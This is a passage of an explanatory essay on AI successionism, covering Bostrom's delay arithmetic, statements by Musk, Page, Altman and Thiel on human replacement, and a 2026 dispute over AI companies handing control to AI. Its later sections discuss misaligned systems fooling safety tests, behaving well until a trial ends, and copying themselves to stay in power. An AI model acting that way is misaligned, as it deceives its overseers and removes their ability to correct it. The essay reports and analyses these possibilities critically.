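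Kulveit describes a common pattern in these debates, in which a successionist defends the modest claim that some kind of succession may happen one day and could even be desirable. Listeners who find this hard to rule out may then accept the much bolder claim that whatever succession is now coming will be good. But someone could believe that a wise and well-informed humanity might choose AI heirs in a thousand years and still want to stop every AI company from creating them today.

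### Does a vast future justify haste?

Many successionists care about the enormous value that the future could contain. AI might spread to other galaxies and support far more life than Earth ever could, so every year of delay would seem to waste a great deal of value.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that our local group of galaxy clusters, the Virgo Supercluster, contains about 10 trillion stars, and assumed that each could support 10 billion people. On those assumptions, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settling it is delayed.

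But Bostrom concluded that anyone trying to maximise the value of the future should care much more about safety than speed. Suppose the future would last *T* years, with roughly the same value each year, and the chance of reaching it is *p*. A delay of *d* years loses *p* × *d* years of expected value, while raising the chance by one percentage point gains 0.01 × *T*. The longest delay worth accepting for that one point is therefore 0.01 × *T* / *p*. If *T* is a billion years, this is about 10 million years when *p* is close to 1 and 20 million when *p* is one half.

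Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by one in 100 million. A successionist who cares most about the distant future should therefore be extremely patient, as long as waiting makes a good outcome even slightly more likely.

One argument for creating a successor quickly is that waiting is dangerous too, because people might destroy themselves in a nuclear war or a pandemic first. Suppose the risk of this is 0.1% a year, or about 1% over ten years. If developers could use those ten years to raise the chance that the successor is worthy from 50% to 60%, the overall chance of success would still rise to about 59%. If they could raise it only to 50.4%, the overall chance would fall slightly below 50%, and it would be better to go ahead at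 once. The argument is serious, but it supports haste only if there is evidence that a delay would achieve almost nothing.

Another is to say that almost any AI successor would be good enough. Then an AI takeover would not be a catastrophe, and waiting would not make us safer. Someone who values energy use for its own sake might accept this. Faggella can't accept it, because he thinks a successor has to be worthy. Nor can anyone who thinks consciousness is what makes the future valuable, unless they are sure a hastily built AI would be conscious.

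Successionists can also follow Land in not appealing to the size of the future. Bostrom's calculation has no force against someone who doesn't want to maximise the total value of all future lives, but that person also can't use the number of those lives to argue for succession.

A vast future may well require machines. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* points out that people can't reach other galaxies as long as their bodies need oxygen, water and food. This is a reason to send machines into space at some point, but almost no reason to remove people from the Earth. If 10 trillion stars are within reach, the successors would give up one ten-trillionth of the total by leaving the Sun and its planets to humanity. They would need some of the solar system's resources to get started, and a strict maximiser would not leave us even one star. But anyone who gives the slightest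 weight to the wishes of living people should let them keep the Sun and its planets.

### Why the idea may spread

Kulveit, who also led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks successionism appeals to intelligent people, despite its weak arguments, partly because it relieves distress. He treats ideas as competing for people's attention and spreading if they benefit their believers, whether or not they are true.

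An engineer who helps build advanced AI may know the arguments that it could end in disaster and still want to think of herself as a good person. She may also dread the disaster, grieve at the thought that human achievements will stop mattering, and want to be on the winning side of history. Technology has mostly made things better during her life, so she finds it hard to believe that her own work could be the exception. Kulveit argues that successionism eases all of these tensions by letting her see herself as a hero who is helping to bring about a wonderful future, even if people have no part in it.

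Kulveit acknowledges that other beliefs can do this too and are more common, such as the belief that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI before anyone else does. He also suggests that chatbots may spread gentler versions of successionism, about partnership between people and AI or the rights of conscious machines, because users give more attention and help to a chatbot that seems to have feelings.

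The account is plausible, but he offers no survey or experiment to support it. Researchers could test whether successionism is more common, as the account implies, among people who build AI than among people who know just as much about it but work elsewhere. The account also explains some believers less well than others, such as Moravec, who published *Mind Children* in 1988, when AI was far too limited to cause its makers much dread.

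One reader objected that Kulveit had psychoanalysed his opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar post about people who fear AI. Believing that the world is in danger can make a person feel important too. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about the spread of belief in AI doom. He thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he put most of his reasons in an appendix because his post was about why the idea spreads.

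People can believe something true because it comforts them. A patient who can't bear the thought of cancer may convince himself that a lump is harmless, and the biopsy may prove him right. Others have reason to put little trust in his opinion because he wants to believe it, but his wish isn't evidence either way about the lump. Likewise, if Kulveit is right, some AI developers' belief in successionism is poor evidence that succession would be good, but their arguments could still be sound.

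## What have powerful technology figures said about replacement?

Elon Musk, Larry Page, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel are the powerful people cited most often in this debate, and none of them is on record as wanting humanity to die out. Musk expects people to lose control of AI and has grown more cheerful about it. Altman and Thiel have both spoken in favour of radically changing human beings. Page sounds the most like a successionist, but only in other people's accounts of a private argument.

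### Musk's statements up to 2025

Musk first hoped to protect humanity from catastrophe by settling Mars. In 2012 he explained this to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis answered that a superintelligence trying to destroy humanity could follow people there, and Musk had no reply, according to Arena Magazine.

In a 2014 tweet, Musk hoped people were not just a "boot loader" for superintelligence, but added that this was, unfortunately, "increasingly probable". He didn't say what would become of people, and the metaphor leaves this unclear, since a bootloader usually stays on the computer after starting the operating system.

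About a year later, Elon Musk told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that people would at best be like pet Labradors. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), its editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded him of this. He replied that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures".

By 2018 Elon Musk was sure that people would lose control of AI. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the result could be terrible or great, but that "we will not control it", according to TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018). That year he also told Axios that he was "still pro-humanity" and that people must merge with machines to overcome the threat from AI. He therefore favoured transforming humanity, but as a defence against a worse outcome.

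He later became much less confident in that defence. In June 2025 he told an audience at Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, that superintelligence would arrive before brain implants could greatly increase people's abilities. He said that even if people had an IQ of 1,000, digital systems would be a billion times ahead, according to LifeSiteNews' *Elon Musk says Neuralink brain implants will ‘augment human capabilities dramatically’*. If he is right about the size of the gap, merging would do little to keep people in control.

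His posts about bootloaders changed too. In April 2024 he wrote that people "may serve as a backup plan for intelligence", a role that would require them to survive. In April 2025 he wrote that humanity "increasingly appears" to be a bootloader, this time without the words "hope" or "unfortunately". Arena Magazine suggests that he had given up trying to reconcile superintelligence with the human future he had spent his life building. Two missing words are weak evidence for that, but he said something similar more openly in July 2025, when xAI launched Grok 4. He said he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

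Around the same time, he also predicted that an AI capable of long-term thinking would "care about increasing the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion*.

### Musk's statements in 2026

Musk gave his fullest explanation to Patel in February. Patel asked whether SpaceX's mission was for AI on Mars to carry on even if something happened to the humans. Musk answered "Yeah", then said he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride". He thought AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years. He said it would be foolish to assume people could keep control if there were eventually a million times more silicon than biological intelligence. Patel said this made Musk a doomer in some sense, and Musk replied that he was only trying to be realistic.

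When Patel asked what a good outcome would look like, Musk mentioned Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. In these books, enormously intelligent machines called Minds run a rich civilisation. Its human members live long, comfortable lives and can do almost anything they like, but they are disempowered because they can't run the civilisation themselves.

Musk thinks AI would keep people around out of curiosity. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, because people are more interesting than rocks. In his view, killing everyone would free up enough resources for only a few more robots, and the AI would lose a great deal of information. Patel objected that an AI could make a million varieties of robot, which might interest it more than people do, and Musk didn't really answer him.

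Curiosity seems a weak protection, since biologists find mice fascinating and still kill millions of them. Musk also pointed out that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected areas for them. Yet chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests, which doesn't require hating them. Musk did say that he was talking about probabilities and that Grok might not adhere to its mission.

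In an interview with The Economist in July, he guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years. Minton Beddoes then asked whether he was sure that people would no longer be in control in ten years. He said they were unlikely to be in control, and compared them to chimpanzees trying to be in charge of humans. The ten-year figure was hers, but he accepted it as the period they were discussing.

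Musk's forecasts imply extremely fast growth if AI needs a million-fold lead to escape control. If AI equals all human intelligence in 2031 and then doubles every year, it would reach a million times the human total in about 2051, after 20 doublings. Reaching that level by 2036 would require doubling every three months. People could lose control at a much smaller ratio, but Musk hasn't said what that ratio is.

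Minton Beddoes also told him that he used to sound worried and now seemed relaxed. He said he couldn't see any way to stop AI, and that even if people had a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because he expected AI to bring abundance for everyone. His philosophy now was to enjoy the ride. He had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause, but he now played that down, saying he was one of many signatories.

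He still supported some safety measures. He proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every week or two and let their competitors test each new model before release. Under his plan, if a company refused to deal with a serious danger, its competitors would alert the government, which could then limit the release. The proposal is evidence that he didn't simply want machines to take over.

In an early October post, he called spreading superintelligence to the stars a "great success" for a bootloader. This is the closest he has come to welcoming replacement, but he didn't say whether people would go too, stay behind, or die out. The post could also mean that this would be the best outcome if people do turn out to be a bootloader. Mother Jones asked xAI whether successionism was company policy and received no immediate answer.

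Musk recorded an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson on August 6, according to HK01, a news site in Hong Kong. It came out on October 20, but it was not a clarification of that post, because he recorded it first. Isaacson asked whether people should always be in charge. Musk said he would like that but thought it very unlikely if AI became vastly superior, as CafeF's *Tôi hy vọng AI sẽ đối xử tốt với chúng ta* (2026) reports. He also said that AI would control itself and that not even the rich would control it, according to TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*. He advised writing fewer stories like *The Terminator*, because AI models learn from everything online.

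On November 22, two days after the claim that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Musk posted that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. In July, Musk had said that an AI able to outthink all of humanity combined was about five years away, so he presumably meant something less than that in November.

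His statements on December 1 were friendlier to humanity. On *God Coded*, a podcast from the Jewish magazine Tablet, he said he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both develop, according to the Romanian news site Gândul (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that he wanted to give AI the American values of freedom of thought and action. He also said that nuclear war or AI might one day destroy humanity, so people should back up human intelligence and consciousness on the Moon and Mars, according to am730, a Hong Kong newspaper.

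Hassabis had criticised this plan in 2012. Patel raised the same objection in February, and Musk replied that he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he was worried about. A Mars colony could well survive a nuclear war on Earth, but it would be much less use against a hostile AI, especially if AI ran the colony's air supply.

Musk's basic forecast has barely changed since 2018. He still thinks people won't control AI far more intelligent than they are, and still says he wants humanity to survive. He used to dread losing control and ask for a slowdown, but now he accepts it and probably wouldn't stop AI if he could. He also owns a large AI business, which gives him a financial reason to believe that stopping AI is impossible and undesirable.

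Zvi goes further in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), concluding that Musk isn't very concerned about whether people survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Musk did tell Patel that it would be good for intelligence to continue into the future, "ideally" including human intelligence. "Ideally" is a strikingly weak word to use about the survival of one's own species. But Musk has often said that he wants people to be there, so Zvi's conclusion isn't a fair summary of Musk's position.

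### Larry Page and the word "speciesist"

Page, who co-founded Google, has said very little in public about the long-term future of humanity. His reputation as a successionist comes from an argument with Musk, then a close friend. Musk told Tucker Carlson on Fox News in April 2023 that in the argument he had asked how they would make sure humanity was all right, and that Page had called him a "speciesist". Musk added that there were witnesses.

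Max Tegmark seems to have been one of them. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he describes a long debate in which Page accused Musk of speciesism for treating some life forms as inferior because they were made of silicon. Tegmark writes that Page defended digital life as a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free.

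Tegmark isn't a neutral witness, since Musk gave $10 million to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute in 2015. But Tegmark's book came out years before Musk founded an AI company, so Musk can't have invented the story to promote the company. The date of the quarrel is less certain. Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while a December 2023 New York Times article places it at his 2015 party. The two men may have had the same argument more than once.

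Page doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the remark. He probably said it, since two people remember it, but no recording exists to show what he said before and after.

The word alone wouldn't make Page a successionist, since someone can think that a conscious machine would matter as much as a person and want both to live. Tegmark's fuller account, if accurate, shows that Page welcomed AI as the next stage of evolution, but Tegmark doesn't say what Page thought would happen to people. In a 2014 TED interview, however, Page himself called Musk's wish to go to Mars to back up humanity a worthy goal, which suggests that he wanted humanity to survive.

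### Sam Altman on merging and on tools

In December 2017 Altman, who now runs OpenAI, published the essay *The Merge* on his blog. He argued that people and machines had already begun to merge, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He expected conflict if two species both wanted to dominate the planet and only one could, so he called a merger "probably our best-case scenario".

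Altman also used Musk's image, guessing that people would either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of the evolutionary tree, or find a way to merge with it successfully. He plainly preferred to merge, so in the essay he welcomed transformation and treated replacement by separate machines as the bad alternative. But his idea of a merger was very broad. It could mean electrodes in the brain, or just becoming close friends with a chatbot, which would leave people as biological as they are now.

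He has also taken the more literal kind seriously. In 2018 he told MIT Technology Review that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud, and that he had joined the waiting list of a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for uploading. More recently he co-founded Merge Labs, which works on connecting brains to computers.

In May 2026 he posted that OpenAI builds tools for people, "not entities to replace them". In both this post and his essay about a new species, he rejects a future in which machines push people aside. His description of AI changed more than his stated preference. In 2017 he described it as a potential rival that people would have to join, and by 2026 he described it as a product that they would use.

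The post is not strong evidence of what he privately wants, because almost any chief executive would say the same to customers who fear for their jobs. It also doesn't rule out economic replacement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a company can replace its staff with such systems whether or not it calls them tools.

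### Peter Thiel's hesitation

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. In June 2025 Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, interviewed him for a podcast. After talking about people in AI who hope to create a successor species or merge their minds with machines, Douthat said he thought Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, started to answer and stopped. Douthat remarked on how long he was taking, and Thiel said that the question had many others implicit in it. Douthat asked more simply whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said "Yes".

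He immediately added that he also wanted radical solutions to human problems. He described the transhumanist ideal as turning the natural body into an immortal one, and complained that changing one's sex was a pathetically small change by comparison. He said that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, and that the orthodox Christian objection would be that even this doesn't go far enough, because people also need to transform their souls.

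He expressed similar views in a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, where he listed the inevitability of death among the ideologies he opposed. He wants to transform people, including himself.

He may have paused because he was unsure whether humanity should survive. He may also have been wondering whether immortals with new bodies would still count as the human race, a difficult question for anyone who wants that kind of immortality. Elsewhere in the interview, he warned that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a totalitarian world government, so he may instead have been wary of agreeing that survival comes first.

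He also did not seem to expect AI to replace anybody soon. He told Douthat that it would probably be about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s, well short of a complete transformation of society.

### The statements side by side

| Speaker and date | Statement | Outcome | Attitude | Source of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, August 2014 | Hopes people are not just a "boot loader" | Unclear | Predicting, with dread | His own post |
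| Page, 2013 or 2015 | Calls Musk a "speciesist" | Unclear | Possibly welcoming | Other people's memories |
| Altman, December 2017 | Merging is probably the best case | Transformation | Welcoming | His own essay |
| Musk, 2018 | People must merge with machines | Transformation | Welcoming, as a defence | Recorded interview |
| Thiel, June 2025 | Humanity should survive and change radically | Transformation | Welcoming | Recorded interview |
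| Musk, February 2026 | People won't be in control but should be "along for the ride" | Disempowerment | Predicting and accepting | Transcript |
| Altman, May 2026 | OpenAI's tools are not meant to replace people | Unclear | Rejecting | His own post |
| Musk, July 2026 | Probably wouldn't press a stop button | Disempowerment | Accepting | Transcript |
| Musk, October 2026 | Spreading superintelligence would be a success | Unclear | Apparently welcoming | His own post |
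| Musk, December 2026 | Wants humanity and AI both to develop | No replacement | Hoping for coexistence | Translated report |

### How much can quotations prove?

A short extract can change what someone seems to believe. Thiel would appear to have no answer in a clip of his interview that ended during his pause, and to have had no doubts in one that contained only his "Yes". The forum post *Elon Musk clearly says he expects AIs can’t stay under control* quotes Musk's "very pro-human" remark to Patel but leaves out the question before it and his "Yeah". Someone who read only that question and the "Yeah" would think he was content for AI to carry on alone. Even in the full transcript, it isn't clear whether he was agreeing with Patel or just starting to speak.

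Jokes are also hard to interpret. In 2015 Altman told an audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The line may have revealed a real fear, but it was also a way to get a laugh, and he certainly wasn't stating a plan. When Musk told Isaacson "I hope the AI is nice to us", Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* called it a joke, while Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported it as a serious hope. The disagreement doesn't matter much here, because Musk said seriously in the same conversation that people were unlikely to stay in control.

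Second-hand reports can attribute an interviewer's words to the speaker. Teslarati writes that Musk told The Economist there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI contributing to human extinction. In the exchange about that figure, the interviewer, Minton Beddoes, brought it up, quoting an interview Musk had given the year before. Musk replied that the risk was "not zero". When she asked whether he still believed the figure, he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. Teslarati also lists ten years until people lose meaningful control as part of Musk's timeline, but Minton Beddoes supplied that number too.

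Translation also makes some quotes less certain. El Cronista's headline quotes Musk's November post as saying that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived, but the article below it uses "undeniable." The difference is harmless here, but a similar slip could matter in a sentence about whether people should survive. Musk's December wish for both humanity and AI to develop comes from a Romanian report of an English conversation, so its general meaning is more reliable than its exact wording.

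People also mistake forecasts for wishes. Musk's bootloader posts of 2014 and 2026 describe much the same future, and the words "hope", "unfortunately" and "great success" are almost the only evidence of his attitude towards it. They suggest a change of mood but don't establish a goal. His forecasts may not be good evidence of what he expects, either. Zvi warns that Musk often says things that are plainly false and that his timelines mean nothing, and investors in Musk's companies like to hear that AI and robots will soon transform the economy.

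Statements that a person repeats over several years to different audiences deserve more trust than a single post. So do statements that are awkward for the speaker, such as Musk's admission to The Economist that by helping to create OpenAI he had sped up the technology he feared. What people say they would choose is also more revealing than a metaphor like the bootloader. For example, when Musk talked about the stop button, he said he would probably let AI continue because it would bring abundance for all. A committed successionist could have defended the same choice without mentioning any benefit to people.

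## Do AI companies intend to hand control to AI?

No leading AI company has announced a plan to put AI in charge of society, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say they oppose the idea. Some people in the industry expect it to happen anyway, and some would welcome it. In November 2026 the companies began arguing about this publicly, often without making clear what kind of control they meant.

In a handover, people deliberately give AI lasting authority. For example, a parliament might pass a law that lets an AI system permanently decide how much the country spends on hospitals and who gets treated first. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights has only automated a task. If the city can no longer cancel the contract because nobody remembers how to run the lights, it has become dependent on AI, but nobody chose that.

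Someone can want AI to run the traffic lights and still be horrified by a law giving it control of society. But automation makes dependence more likely, and a society that depended on AI for everything could end up as powerless as one that had voted to hand over control. A company can therefore sincerely oppose a handover while selling products that lead to much the same result.

### Who expects a handover?

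Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in AI already assume that humans will stop running the world. He made this claim in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 and adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published as his own view, not the company's. He calls the consensus silent because people usually whisper it or leave others to infer it.

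Much of his argument resembles the case for gradual disempowerment. If AI ran companies better than people could, owners would have a strong incentive to stop interfering, and markets might come to serve machines' demands at least as much as people's. Ball doesn't claim to know what would follow. Machines that valued people highly might share their wealth with them, or people might matter less and less.

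The essay mostly describes a drift toward AI rule that nobody has to want, so it is better evidence of how people could lose control than of anyone's intention to give it away. A consensus that people seldom express is also very hard to check. Ball told Axios that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that people don't always think it's good.

Teslo found similar views in San Francisco, where she had moved three weeks before publishing her essay. She writes that many people there see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. The AI company employee who told her that superintelligence could no longer be stopped also said that permanent disempowerment was much better than everyone dying, which was what he feared most. He was accepting a handover as the lesser evil, which is different from trying to bring one about.

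She has also overheard people say that it would be fine for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, but she thinks few people hold this view and most want humanity to survive. Her conversations show that some people in the industry talk casually about handing over control, but not how common the view is, because people who move to San Francisco to work on AI and discuss its future with a writer are not a random sample.

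Scott Alexander is more openly in favour of a handover. He has described several versions, and as Teslo understands him, he prefers one he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were convinced it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Teslo says the most concrete account of a handover is in *AI 2040*, a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and other prominent members of the AI safety community. Zvi writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that several of the proposal's plans involve working for a global pause in AI development. The proposal is therefore not a call for a quick handover. Alexander also considers a pause the best option, though he doubts that it will happen. Someone who wants a trustworthy AI to run the world one day can consistently support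 a pause, because it would give people more time to make the AI trustworthy.

### What Axios reported about Anthropic

On November 25, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). The story reported a common view at Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI.

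| Claim | Where it comes from | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Some employees agree that humanity will, and often should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems | Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions | A handover |
| Anthropic's vision was a "utopia ruled by god in a box" | A company slide from several years ago, made public in a lawsuit | A handover, if meant seriously |
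| People will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI | Dario Amodei, New York Times interview, February 2026 | Tasks |
| Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies use them first | Amodei, CBS interview, February 2026 | A task, but one that involves killing |
| AI systems will lead research and give orders to people | Amodei, interview, November 2024 | Management |
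| AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people | Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | Control of the economy |

The central claim rests on the unnamed sources. They may well be right, and employees who discuss their company's private debates have good reason to stay anonymous. But Mills doesn't say how many employees hold the view, so a "consensus" among "some employees" could mean a dozen people or a thousand.

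The full slide is less damning. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in his newsletter Obsolete, attributes it to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Kaplan was asking what the company's vision for a better world was in 5, 10 and 15 years. He bracketed the words about a god in a box and wrote "=infinity!?" next to the 15. This looks like a note to start a discussion, and the phrase may be a joke. It is also contradictory, since AI researchers use "box" for a system kept isolated so that it can't act on the world, and such a system could hardly rule a utopia. Still, jokes often draw on what people already think, and the slide suggests that someone senior had at least considered the idea.

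The statement about distributing resources is the closest Amodei himself comes to describing a handover. An AI that decided what to reward would control people's incomes and, through those, much of what they did. However, he offered this as one possible future economy and said the AI's judgements could be "derived from human values". The remark about weapons concerns a different danger, the loss of soldiers who can refuse to fire.

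The headline referred to "surrendering human free will", which goes much further than giving up some decision-making power. Zvi calls the story's framing uncharitable at best and points out that he gives AI some decision-making power whenever he lets Claude write code.

### Amodei's denial and its critics

Amodei replied the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will and said that turning government over to AI was "a terrible idea".

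His main reason was legitimacy. For thousands of years, he wrote, supporters of autocracy have claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but thought that even if it were true, people should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He applied the same argument to AI. He also said that what he had written about the danger of AI companies seizing power obviously covered a company that seized power and gave it to an AI.

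Amodei said the story had confused governing the world with doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He often favours automating jobs, but he has several reservations. AI that builds its own successors could improve faster than people can control it. Automation could put people out of work too quickly for them to adapt. Researchers may not be able to trust an AI's work on alignment, and people may want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better.

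Zvi compared the denial with Amodei's other public statements and found them consistent, so Amodei probably didn't invent his position to reassure Anthropic's new shareholders. He might hold different views in private, but the quotations in the Axios story don't show that he does.

Dario Amodei addressed some of his earlier remarks, although *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, says he didn't. He defended his remark about weapons by noting that Anthropic had refused to let its current models be used in autonomous weapons, at some risk to the company. He also cited *Machines of Loving Grace*, but only a section on how AI could help citizens find common ground. He didn't mention the passage about AI distributing resources, which most needed explaining.

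Axios stood by its reporting. Its follow-up, reposted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), says that people familiar with company discussions still say it is common to believe that AI will take over decisions people now make. Both accounts could be true, because Amodei was describing his own opinion and the sources were describing other people's. Many employees could also expect AI to take over decisions without wanting it to run the government.

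Lovely rejects the denial for a different reason. He argues that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AI that can replace human labour at all, and he doubts that any country's voters would agree to it. Anthropic once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles it uses to train Claude, but the company decided whether and how to use their suggestions. Lovely considers this little more than market research.

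He also cites two interviews. In February, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that representative governments might one day have a say in those principles, but that he wouldn't give them one now because legislatures are so slow. In September, a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He said he would hand it to "the right combination of governments", then softened this to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", which he said would take years to arrange.

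In both answers people would stay in charge, so they don't show that Amodei wants AI to rule. But they show how much power he expects Anthropic to keep in the meantime. According to Lovely, Amodei has written that "powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about both dates, the technology will arrive years before the institutions he thinks should govern it. Until those institutions exist, a few executives would make the most important decisions, with more and more help from their own AI.

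### What Anthropic's rivals say

Sam Altman said in November that he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". The Straits Times reports that he also said curing cancer in exchange for losing all control and voice in the future was "a terrible sales pitch". In the second remark he was partly talking about what the public would accept, and he didn't explain how people would keep control. OpenAI is also trying to automate AI research, so the risk that AI will build AI faster than people can follow applies to it as much as to Anthropic.

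Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer leading Meta's own attempt to build superintelligence, posted on November 22 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He was responding to Anthropic's announcement of a breakthrough in mathematics, which he saw as a sign that superintelligence was coming. In the sentence that news reports quoted from his post, he did not say how people could stay in charge of such a system.

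All three companies have commercial reasons to reject a handover in public. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of surrendering decisions, because they fear it will add to a growing backlash against AI. Chief executives would also not want to argue against Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, who had just told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

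Anthropic's rivals also gain if customers and politicians think Anthropic wants machines to rule. Zvi believes that "top AI executives" in the story mostly means OpenAI, which he says often promotes this claim. Ball, who helped name the silent consensus, works at OpenAI. He writes in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that his team reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer and helps shape its policy on frontier AI. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he says the team's overall question is how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights and agency. His job gives him a reason to draw attention to the silent consensus, but he accuses the AI industry in general, not just Anthropic.

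Amodei accused some rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they repeat slogans about human control while offering products that automate tasks in much the same way as Anthropic's. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is largely right about the products. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that do longer and longer tasks with less supervision.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed the silent consensus, according to Zvi. Because he works on this problem at Anthropic, his denial shows that the view isn't universal there, though it may still be common. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, also wants people to keep control and has proposed a way to do it.

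An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" is more doubtful. In a comment that Zvi quotes, he says it is easy to oppose handing over control in principle, but organisations do best when they embrace AI. Whatever their original goals, he says, they end up giving more of themselves to it. If he is right, a company's sincere opposition to a handover may do little to prevent one.

### Should a better decision-maker be in charge?

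Supporters of a handover usually start with self-driving cars. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If AI drivers could reduce that to 10,000, refusing to use them would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, which would be hard to justify by saying that people should be in charge of steering. According to Mills, Amodei and others reason that once AI is clearly better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it becomes irrational, and perhaps unethical, not to let it do so.

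The same argument seems to work in one field after another. Lovely, who opposes a handover, admits that if robots were much better surgeons, it could become wrong to let people operate. If AI understood what people wanted and was far better at achieving it, leaving people in charge might eventually seem like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship. People have also governed themselves poorly, fighting two world wars and building enough nuclear weapons to destroy most of their cities.

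But the evidence gets weaker as the decisions get bigger. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so a fleet of self-driving cars has to cover billions of miles before anyone can be confident that it is safer than human drivers. Large fleets can do that, but a country may face only one decision about going to war in a decade, and nobody can test whether the other choice would have been better.

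People agree that fewer road deaths are better, but disagree about how much to tax the rich or whether to allow abortion. Even an AI that predicted the effects of each policy perfectly would have to choose between people who want different things. Amodei's point about legitimacy is strongest on such questions. Citizens who lose an election can accept the result because they had a vote and will have another.

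An AI could legitimately hold some roles in government. Voters might choose an AI to set interest rates, much as they let central bankers do now, and keep the power to dismiss it. The legitimacy objection applies to authority that citizens never granted or can't take back.

Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to be trusted with society. Alexander's proposal assumes people have already done this, but good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good goals. Suppose one in ten systems is misaligned, aligned systems always pass the safety tests, and misaligned ones fool the testers half the time. Of 100 systems, 90 aligned and 5 misaligned ones would pass, so a system that passed would still have a 1 in 19 chance of being misaligned. Repeating the same tests would not help if the misaligned systems that passed could fool the testers again.

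A 1 in 19 chance of failure might be acceptable for a decision that people could reverse, but they could not reverse a permanent handover. Dictators eventually die, and their successors are sometimes better, but an AI could copy itself onto new hardware and stay in power indefinitely. A trial period would not solve the problem, because a misaligned system could behave well until the trial was over.

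Without permanent AI rule, people might destroy themselves, which would be irreversible too. This would be a strong argument for such rule if the only alternative were near-certain disaster, but people could also use AI to cure diseases, warn of pandemics and check one another's decisions while keeping the power to stop it. The lives saved by self-driving cars are a reason to automate driving, but saving them doesn't require giving AI permanent authority over anything else.

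### Is there a plan for staying in control?

Zvi argues that most AI companies know a handover would be deeply unpopular but have nothing better to offer, which he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks the alternatives people suggest are all either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence.

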